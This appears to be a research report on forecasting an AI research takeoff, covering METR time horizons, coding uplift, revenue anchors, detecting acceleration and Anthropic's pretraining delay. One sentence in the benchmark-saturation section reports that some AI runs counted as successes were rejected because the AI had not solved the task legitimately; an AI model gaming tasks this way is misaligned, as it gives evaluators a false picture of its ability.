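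Gundlach is also skeptical that data quality explains so much. A 2024 replication matched GPT-2's largest version on one benchmark with about a third as much training text. But OpenAI had probably repeated its text many times, and its model was the wrong size for the amount of data. Gundlach guesses that improving the data without adding more of it raised efficiency only two- to fourfold over the period.

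For takeoff, where the data comes from matters more than how much data contributed to past progress. If AI can filter text, write training problems and check the answers, then improving data is another kind of software research that AI can automate. Patel and Han report a comment by Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements to datasets look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. If progress instead depends on records of people doing real jobs, collecting them could take years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such bottlenecks would slow the feedback loop but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

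A lab could test this by extending Patel and Han's design. It would train models with old and new recipes, old and new pretraining data, and old and new reinforcement learning tasks, in every combination and at several scales. It would also include a dataset that AI built from only the old material, with no new human work. If that dataset captured most of the gain from the newer human-assisted one, the lab could expect data to keep improving during a takeoff. If it captured very little, the lab might still have to wait for outside data, even with excellent algorithms. The final tests should use tasks that nobody had in mind when building the datasets, because a dataset that resembles the benchmark can look better than it is.

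### Readings that would favor each model

The most useful measurement would be a reference run that a lab repeated every few months. Each time, the lab would train a model with the same amount of compute but its latest algorithms and data, then calculate how much less compute it would now need to match the previous result. If experiment compute also stayed flat while AI labor grew, the trend would show whether labor alone can speed up software progress.

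If the efficiency gain rose from 1.6x a year to 3x, software progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. With Redwood Research's weights, that speedup would take roughly a fivefold increase in research labor, while with the middle values of METR's simpler timelines model it would take more than a 50-fold increase. In GATE, a fivefold increase in the software research budget would raise the yearly gain only from 1.6x to about 1.8x.

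| What happens as AI labor grows and compute stays flat | Model it favors |
|---|---|
| The yearly gain keeps rising when the lab switches to newer AI researchers, even without running more of them | AI 2027, since better taste is doing the work |
| The yearly gain rises as the lab runs more AI researchers, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last | Semi-endogenous models with r above 1 |
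| The yearly gain barely changes, but efficiency still improves quickly in training runs that keep getting larger | Compute-centric models |
| The yearly gain rises briefly, then falls back despite much more labor | The compute-bottleneck view, or an r well below 1 |

A lab would need at least a year of these results, since the speedrun record barely improved for six months before progress resumed. It should also repeat the reference run at two or more fixed sizes. If new algorithms helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, progress at the smaller size would understate what the lab could achieve with all its chips. That difference would also suggest that the next improvements might need more chips than the lab has.

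## How benchmark scores are converted into model parameters

A modeler who estimates that effective compute is growing 13-fold a year still has to estimate how much of it an Automated Coder (AC) would need. According to the AI Futures Project, compute-centric models such as Davidson's and GATE start from the computation needed to train something like a human brain, a method Cotra used in 2020. The AI Futures Model instead extrapolates from tests of what AI can already do, so a new benchmark result can change its AC forecast without changing the other two models' default thresholds.

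### From a time horizon to a date

The main input is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives each AI agent six attempts at every task. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. In early 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours.

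The AI Futures Model turns horizons into a date in four steps:

1. It takes the trend in horizons by release date and replaces the dates with estimates of effective compute.
2. It extends that trend to longer horizons.
3. It assumes a horizon at which AI could replace a lab's coders, and reads off the effective compute required.
4. It simulates when a lab will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up research along the way.

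Suppose the AC needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 10.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. If horizons double every four months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, each doubling takes about 2.35 times as much effective compute. The AC then needs roughly 7,000 times as much effective compute as the models of March 2026, or about 28,000 times as much if the required horizon is three working years.

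An error in the 13-fold estimate barely affects the date if growth stays steady, because the model uses the same estimate to set the requirement and to calculate when a lab meets it. The error matters once growth changes, for example because AI accelerates research or chip supply slows.

### The required horizon is a guess

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the median date for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

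In a simple calculation with steady doublings, the shorter doubling time would bring the AC forward by about 18 months and the lower requirement by another six. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about 18 months in total, so these figures are only a rough guide to the relative size of the two effects. No measurement supports a requirement of one year over one of three years, and the plausible range is much wider. Raising the requirement from one month to ten years would delay the AC by 2.3 years, even with a four-month doubling time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project acknowledge this problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where they doubt that any finite horizon necessarily corresponds to the AC.

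One difficulty is that METR's tasks are tidier than a lab's real work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR counts a task as two hours long if it would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

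If the AC needs a one-year horizon on real work, a constant 33-fold gap would delay it by about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. But part of the gap may be an artifact, because real work includes some tasks that nobody could complete as specified, while METR mostly uses tasks that people have finished.

Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

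### Steady or shrinking doubling times

The second step depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much effective compute as the one before. The next table starts from a 1.5-hour horizon in March 2026 and a first doubling time of four months. It leaves out any further acceleration from AI.

| Each later doubling takes | AC date if it needs a one-year horizon | AC date if it needs a three-year horizon |
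|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | June 2028 | August 2028 |
| The same time | September 2029 | March 2030 |
| 10% more time | November 2031 | April 2033 |

If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so the choice of required horizon hardly matters, but it matters a lot if doublings get slower. This is why Kwa could move the model's AC date from 2028 to 2049 by changing only the parameter that controls the shape of the trend.

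The data so far are not enough to determine the shape of the growth curve. METR found that an exponential fitted time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But growth has been faster recently. METR (2026) calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

That pattern could mean that doublings are steadily getting quicker, or that labs had a single burst of progress when they scaled up reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, favors the second explanation and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo also favored the second explanation in December 2025. The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for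 older models went down and those for newer ones went up.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, reports the latest measurements. Public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The January figure for models since 2024 was 2.9 months, so doublings don't appear to have become quicker during 2026, although the tasks have changed and the two figures aren't strictly comparable. This is some evidence against a strongly faster-than-exponential trend, but the current doubling rate is still fast enough to bring a one-year horizon within a few years.

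### Why research benchmarks stopped being informative

METR had to write new tasks because models had solved most of the old ones. These included RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that once looked like a direct test of whether AI could do a lab's work. When a model succeeds at almost every task, its score shows only that its ability is above the hardest tasks. The fitted curve of success rate against task length then crosses 50% at a length beyond most of the data, and a few long tasks determine the estimate.

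By February 2026, METR considered even its expanded task set nearly saturated, which made the estimate for Opus 4.6 imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the model a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

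The long tasks were also the least well measured. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Metavert adds that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the AI had not solved the task legitimately.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a 3.6-month doubling time, an error that large would move the AC date by about four months, much less than uncertainty about the required horizon could move it. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias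 that the analysis did not test.

Longer tasks solve only part of the problem with research benchmarks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. An even higher score on a problem like those in RE-Bench, where a program scores each attempt, would show that AI is getting better at optimizing for a fixed target, but not whether it could have chosen that target itself.

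Saturation also makes it easy to overreact to a single result. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure, on harder tasks, was 27 hours, close to the original median.

### Uplift and revenue as alternative anchors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that the AC needs. The authors' favorite extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

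months until AC = D × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

D is the doubling time of the excess. With Kokotajlo's medians, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | AC date |
|---|---|
| Uplift of 2 now and 20 at AC, doubling time of 5 months | May 2028 |
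| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 now | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now | Spring 2030 |

An advantage of this method is that its result depends little on the endpoint. Using the full model's value of 32 instead of 20 delays the AC by only three or four months. Current uplift has a larger effect, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a rough lower bound because it was the lower result in METR's second trial with developers.

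The doubling time comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew 12-fold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

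Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it had grown over the period. That is true if staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor. If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed by about half, as the developers in METR's first trial did, a reported uplift of 1.25 was really 0.83. The starting excess would then be negative, and the method couldn't calculate a doubling time from those two figures.

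The second new anchor is revenue, which is easier to measure and reflects how useful AI is in messy real work, at least to paying customers. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualized revenue was still growing about tenfold per year even after it passed $10 billion. Claude Code alone had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release.

The threshold is again the weak point. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had declined to use revenue, partly because nobody knows what level would correspond to the AI it was trying to forecast. If a hypothetical company's revenue grows tenfold a year, it goes from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year, so a modeler unsure which figure corresponds to an automated coder is unsure of the date by a year. If revenue only triples each year, that uncertainty grows to 2.1 years. Revenue can also rise because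 a company raises prices or takes customers from a rival, neither of which brings an automated coder closer.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent measurements, because the same AI models drive all three trends and the same few people chose the thresholds. Their overall median forecasts for the AC still differed, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

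### Does "twice as fast" depend on the units?

In November, Lifland and colleagues based another conversion on the uplift from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extrapolated the growth in uplift per point and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or December 2027, depending on how much automation they assumed a year earlier. Such a calculation assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents the same improvement as a point gained in 2024.

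Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI meets that condition. A benchmark point has no fixed size, unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. At best, Lewis says, benchmarks rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another.

Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have time horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. The second year's gain is four times the first in hours but equal to it in doublings. Another scale could keep the models in the same order and show a slowdown. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is similarly sensitive because it depends on assumptions about task difficulty.

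Human time is arguably a meaningful unit, unlike an index point. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* says it puts very different tests on one scale, so forecasters can compare a model that barely writes a paragraph with one that writes complex programs. But equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and estimated that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. By that estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

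Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in the data, but their result suggests that some of the rapid growth after 2023 came from models crossing an easy stretch of the scale. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour.

Differently constructed scales show similar changes. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which is slightly more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which isn't based on how long tasks take humans, also shows progress becoming about twice as fast from early 2024. However, most benchmarks favor tasks with checkable answers, so both measures could exaggerate progress on other kinds of work.

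The takeoff models can also avoid part of the problem by measuring progress in compute. If a new model does as well as last year's methods would have done with 13 times the training compute, rescaling the test doesn't change that. Researcher uplift also has a meaningful unit, since it compares speeds. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pace measured in index points than against the takeoff models, but most of the public evidence for acceleration is in index points.

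### What benchmarks can say about the takeoff itself

The AI Futures Model uses horizons, uplift and revenue to estimate when coding becomes fully automated. Progress after that depends mainly on how fast research taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find, and the model sets those parameters from other evidence. Two simulations could match every horizon measurement until coding is fully automated in November 2027, then diverge widely because AI research taste improves quickly in one and slowly in the other.

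Benchmarks provide some indirect evidence about takeoff speed. An early AC makes a fast takeoff more likely in the model. If horizons lengthened sharply with small increases in effective compute, that would suggest a narrow gap between partial and full automation in Davidson's model. Tadepalli's model also uses horizons, but only for the returns to capability, and efficiency is usually the tighter constraint.

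Tests of judgment would be better evidence about takeoff speed, and METR has begun to include them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit a slow takeoff better than a fast one because they suggest that coding could be automated well before AI has good research taste. They don't yet show how quickly judgment is improving, since a test that every model fails can't measure how close any of them is to succeeding.

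## How soon the data could settle the disagreement

Some forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in less than a year. If they are right, evidence that takes a year to collect will come too late to serve as a warning.

### Forecasts since METR's assessment

METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled moved several forecasts sharply. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

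Their methods give a range of dates.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

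The taste, automation and staff-uplift extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates earlier. But staff probably overstate their uplift, and correcting for that would make the staff-uplift date later.

Cotra goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI that speeds them up again. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

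Not everyone moved this far. Tadepalli doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027, partly because faster AI research may not help much with collecting data in other fields. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives no date but separates two questions that the forecasts tend to merge. METR's finding is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than Davidson had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward, which Davidson says "could still go either way".

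Davidson reaches this view by splitting the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first step now looks much stronger to him, because about two years' worth of progress on the capability index produced a surprisingly large amount of extra labor. The second looks only slightly stronger, because compute could still become a bottleneck later. The third looks a bit stronger, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably came from progress being easier than expected. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up has to raise their estimate of at least one of these steps, unless other inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

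The recent forecasting record gives some reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But those forecasts were about capabilities, and accuracy on them doesn't show that someone can predict what happens once AI does the research.

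### When a steady pace and a rising pace separate

Suppose two labs are improving their models twice as fast as they used to. One stays at that pace, while the other's pace doubles every six months. The table shows how many months each lab's progress would have taken at the old pace.

| Time elapsed | Steady lab | Accelerating lab | Accelerating lab's average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
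| 6 months | 12 | 17 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 24 | 52 | 4.3 |
| 18 months | 36 | 121 | 6.7 |

Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimated that superintelligence is ten years' worth of progress beyond full automation. The accelerating lab makes that much progress in 18 months, and the steady lab takes five years. To do it within a year, as in Cotra's extrapolation, a lab starting at the same pace would have to double its pace about every three months. Reaching superintelligence from today would take more progress than this, because research isn't fully automated yet.

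METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's pace ran from 1.5 to 2.8. After three months, the accelerating lab's average of 2.4 is well inside that interval. After six months, its average of 2.9 is just above the interval but equals the highest figure METR got by changing the assumptions of its analysis. The difference becomes too large for any published range to cover only after a year or so.

Shorter periods also give less precise estimates. METR's interval, based on about a year of recent models, implies a typical error of about 0.33 in the pace. If new models keep appearing at the same rate, halving the period makes the trend's error about 2.8 times larger. After six months, the difference between the two labs would be about as large as the error, and the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.6.

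The next table shows roughly when the likelihood ratio would reach 10, if the measurements came out exactly as predicted.

| Accelerating lab's pace doubles every | Time until the ratio reaches 10 | Its pace by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 8 |
| 6 months | 8 months | 5 |
| 12 months | 11 months | 4 |

Faster acceleration shortens the takeoff more than it shortens the wait for clear evidence of acceleration. By the time anyone could be fairly sure that the fastest lab in the table was accelerating, it would already be improving its models eight times as fast as it used to.

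These times are approximate. They account only for errors in the scores, so they are too short if the index becomes unreliable as models approach the maximum on its benchmarks. But errors in the choice of method would partly cancel out if evaluators used the same method throughout.

July 2027, eight months after METR's November report, is around the earliest SAR date from the simple extrapolations and five months after the date from the filtered model. If the fast forecasts are right, index scores alone probably won't confirm them before AI research is fully automated. However, a lab whose pace was still about 2 by mid-2027 would have fairly good evidence against a six-month doubling time, and several years left to act on it.

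A later slowdown would be harder to rule out. Davidson considers it plausible that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. Suppose a third lab accelerates like the second but is limited to three times today's pace, or six times the old rate. It would reach that limit after nine and a half months. After a year, it would have made 50 months' worth of progress, compared with 52 without a limit, which is too small a difference to measure. After 18 months the difference would be larger, at 86 months compared with 121, but by then the lab without a limit would have made ten years' worth of progress. Data on the pace of progress could therefore show that a takeoff was under way long before they showed whether compute would stop it.

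### What delays an answer

The acceleration in 2026 was slow to show up in public data. Soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell from one model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. Todd listed several things to watch over the next three months, including Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability, the scores of the next one or two big releases, and Anthropic's revenue.

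In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. They made their large revisions in November, after METR published findings from inside Anthropic. This is only one case, but it suggests that three more months of public benchmark results may do little to settle the disagreement.

One reason is that Mowshowitz finds the acceleration clear only when unreleased models are included. Public releases still provide some evidence. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. But one score has little effect on a trend, and outsiders don't know how much better the lab's newest internal model is.

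Redactions also hide the reasons behind the conclusions. Bot Mutiny notes that METR published no acceleration figures for separate stages of training and no forecasts for future models, so someone who doubts the doubled pace can't check whether, say, progress has sped up in reinforcement learning but not in pretraining. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

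Independent reviews also take time; METR's took eleven weeks. If evaluators waited for eight months of data before starting a similar review, the accelerating lab in the example would make another 15 months' worth of progress during the review. Evaluators who work permanently inside a lab could avoid most of that delay. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he proposes requiring them at all frontier companies.

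Changes in compute can also look like a stronger feedback loop. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so labs regularly have new chips to divide between training, experiments and customers. Suppose a lab working at twice its old pace suddenly had twice as much experiment compute as its trend implied. With Redwood Research's weights, it would speed up to about 2.6 times the old pace, most of the way to the accelerating lab's six-month average of 2.9, without any improvement in AI labor.

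The price of compute is one signal that labs can't withhold. Todd argues that this price should rise toward the value of the work AI can do with the compute. Rental prices usually fall by about 30% a year, but they rose 30% in the four months before Todd's article. A continued rise would show that AI labor is becoming more valuable, but not whether the cause is a lab automating its research or ordinary customers buying more coding help.

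Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one occurs and the forecast fails, the failure could be hard to interpret. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule would delay a SAR by a median of about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would delay a SAR by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout takeoff. These estimates limit how much of a missed forecast a waiting period could explain. For example, a 14-day wait wouldn't explain the absence of a SAR at the end of 2028.

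### Anthropic's training delay as an experiment

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the company's model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

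An interruption like this could in principle show how much AI progress depends on large training runs. A model in which progress comes mainly from training compute would predict a longer delay in capabilities than one in which software research continues during the interruption. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the interruption delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

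But nobody can observe when those capabilities would have arrived without the delay. A rival lab would be a poor comparison because it has different staff, models and compute. Anthropic also changed several things at once. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Slower progress could come from that move, from tighter security or from the missing training run.

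The delay is also too short to measure how much experiments matter. Suppose Anthropic used the free chips to increase experiment compute by a third. Software progress would speed up by 14% with Redwood's weight on compute and by 22% with the higher weight in METR's simpler model. If software efficiency used to triple each year and now grows 2.5 times as fast, it would rise over six weeks by 43% in the first case and 47% in the second, a difference that measurement error would easily hide.

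Anthropic could still learn something about software progress by comparing two training recipes. It presumably had one nearly ready in November and will have a better one in January. It could train small models with both recipes, using the same compute, and compare their efficiency. Six weeks of progress at the old rate would improve efficiency by about 14%, while progress at 2.5 times that rate would improve it by about 37%. Repeated runs at several sizes could probably distinguish the two rates, but they wouldn't show whether AI caused any speedup.

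The 14-day waiting period might make a better experiment. If safety researchers can use a new model immediately while capabilities researchers wait, the safety teams can serve as a comparison group. Anthropic could record how long similar tasks take in both groups before and after the capabilities teams get access. The change would show how much one new model raises productivity on real work. Two weeks is too short to detect a change in software progress, but repeating the comparison with each new model would produce a trend in uplift, which would directly test the first step of Davidson's feedback loop.

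### What labs could publish at little cost

Randomizing compute budgets and testing research taste at equal budgets would provide better evidence about compute bottlenecks and taste, but these experiments would use scarce chips and researchers' time. Publishing existing records would take much less of both, and the data Anthropic showed METR suggest that the company already tracks much of what outsiders need.

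| What a lab could publish | Dispute it would inform |
|---|---|
| Experiment compute each quarter, relative to October 2025 | How much of the acceleration came from extra compute rather than AI labor |
| Number of capabilities researchers | Whether faster hiring contributed, and how large r is |
| Share of researchers' time spent coding | How much uplift a given rise in code output implies |
| Internal index scores, including unreleased models, with dates | Whether the pace is steady or still rising |
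| Efficiency gains from new algorithms, with the size of the test runs | Whether software progress could accelerate with fixed compute |
| Dates when researchers got access to each new model | How quickly better AI feeds back into research |

Experiment compute should probably be the first figure labs publish. It would help settle the dispute over what caused Anthropic's acceleration, and a lab could report it as a ratio without revealing how many chips it has. Data on headcount and time use are also unlikely to help a competitor much.

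Index scores are more commercially sensitive because they show rivals how far ahead a lab is, but publishing them often would settle the disagreement sooner. If labs published four times as many independent scores, the steady and accelerating labs in the example could be told apart after about six months instead of eight. Scores for several versions of one model would help less, since their errors would be similar. Waiting a few months before publishing would protect a lab's secrets, but it would use up much of the warning time in a fast takeoff.

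Data on algorithmic progress would be the most useful for estimating what happens after full automation. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for releasing it, since AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions. Algorithms that work best in large training runs may make past software progress look faster than it was. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this bias is small if labs measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

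He illustrates this with a made-up algorithm that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the benefit rises smoothly, growth in compute adds only about 4% to the algorithm's benefit from one quarterly measurement to the next. A comparison over ten years would count almost the whole increase as software progress. Labs would therefore need to publish how they measured each gain as well as its size.

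Forecasters can make new data more useful by committing to predictions in advance. METR ran a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, on the possibility that automated research could compress years of progress into months. Its premise was that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, a much looser timescale than the November forecasts. A new round could ask for the average pace at a named lab between November 2026 and July 2027, measured with a fixed version of METR's index. A forecaster who expects the current pace to continue would answer 2, and one who expects it to double every six months would answer about 3.3. Both could also state how they would adjust their answers for extra experiment compute or deliberate delay.
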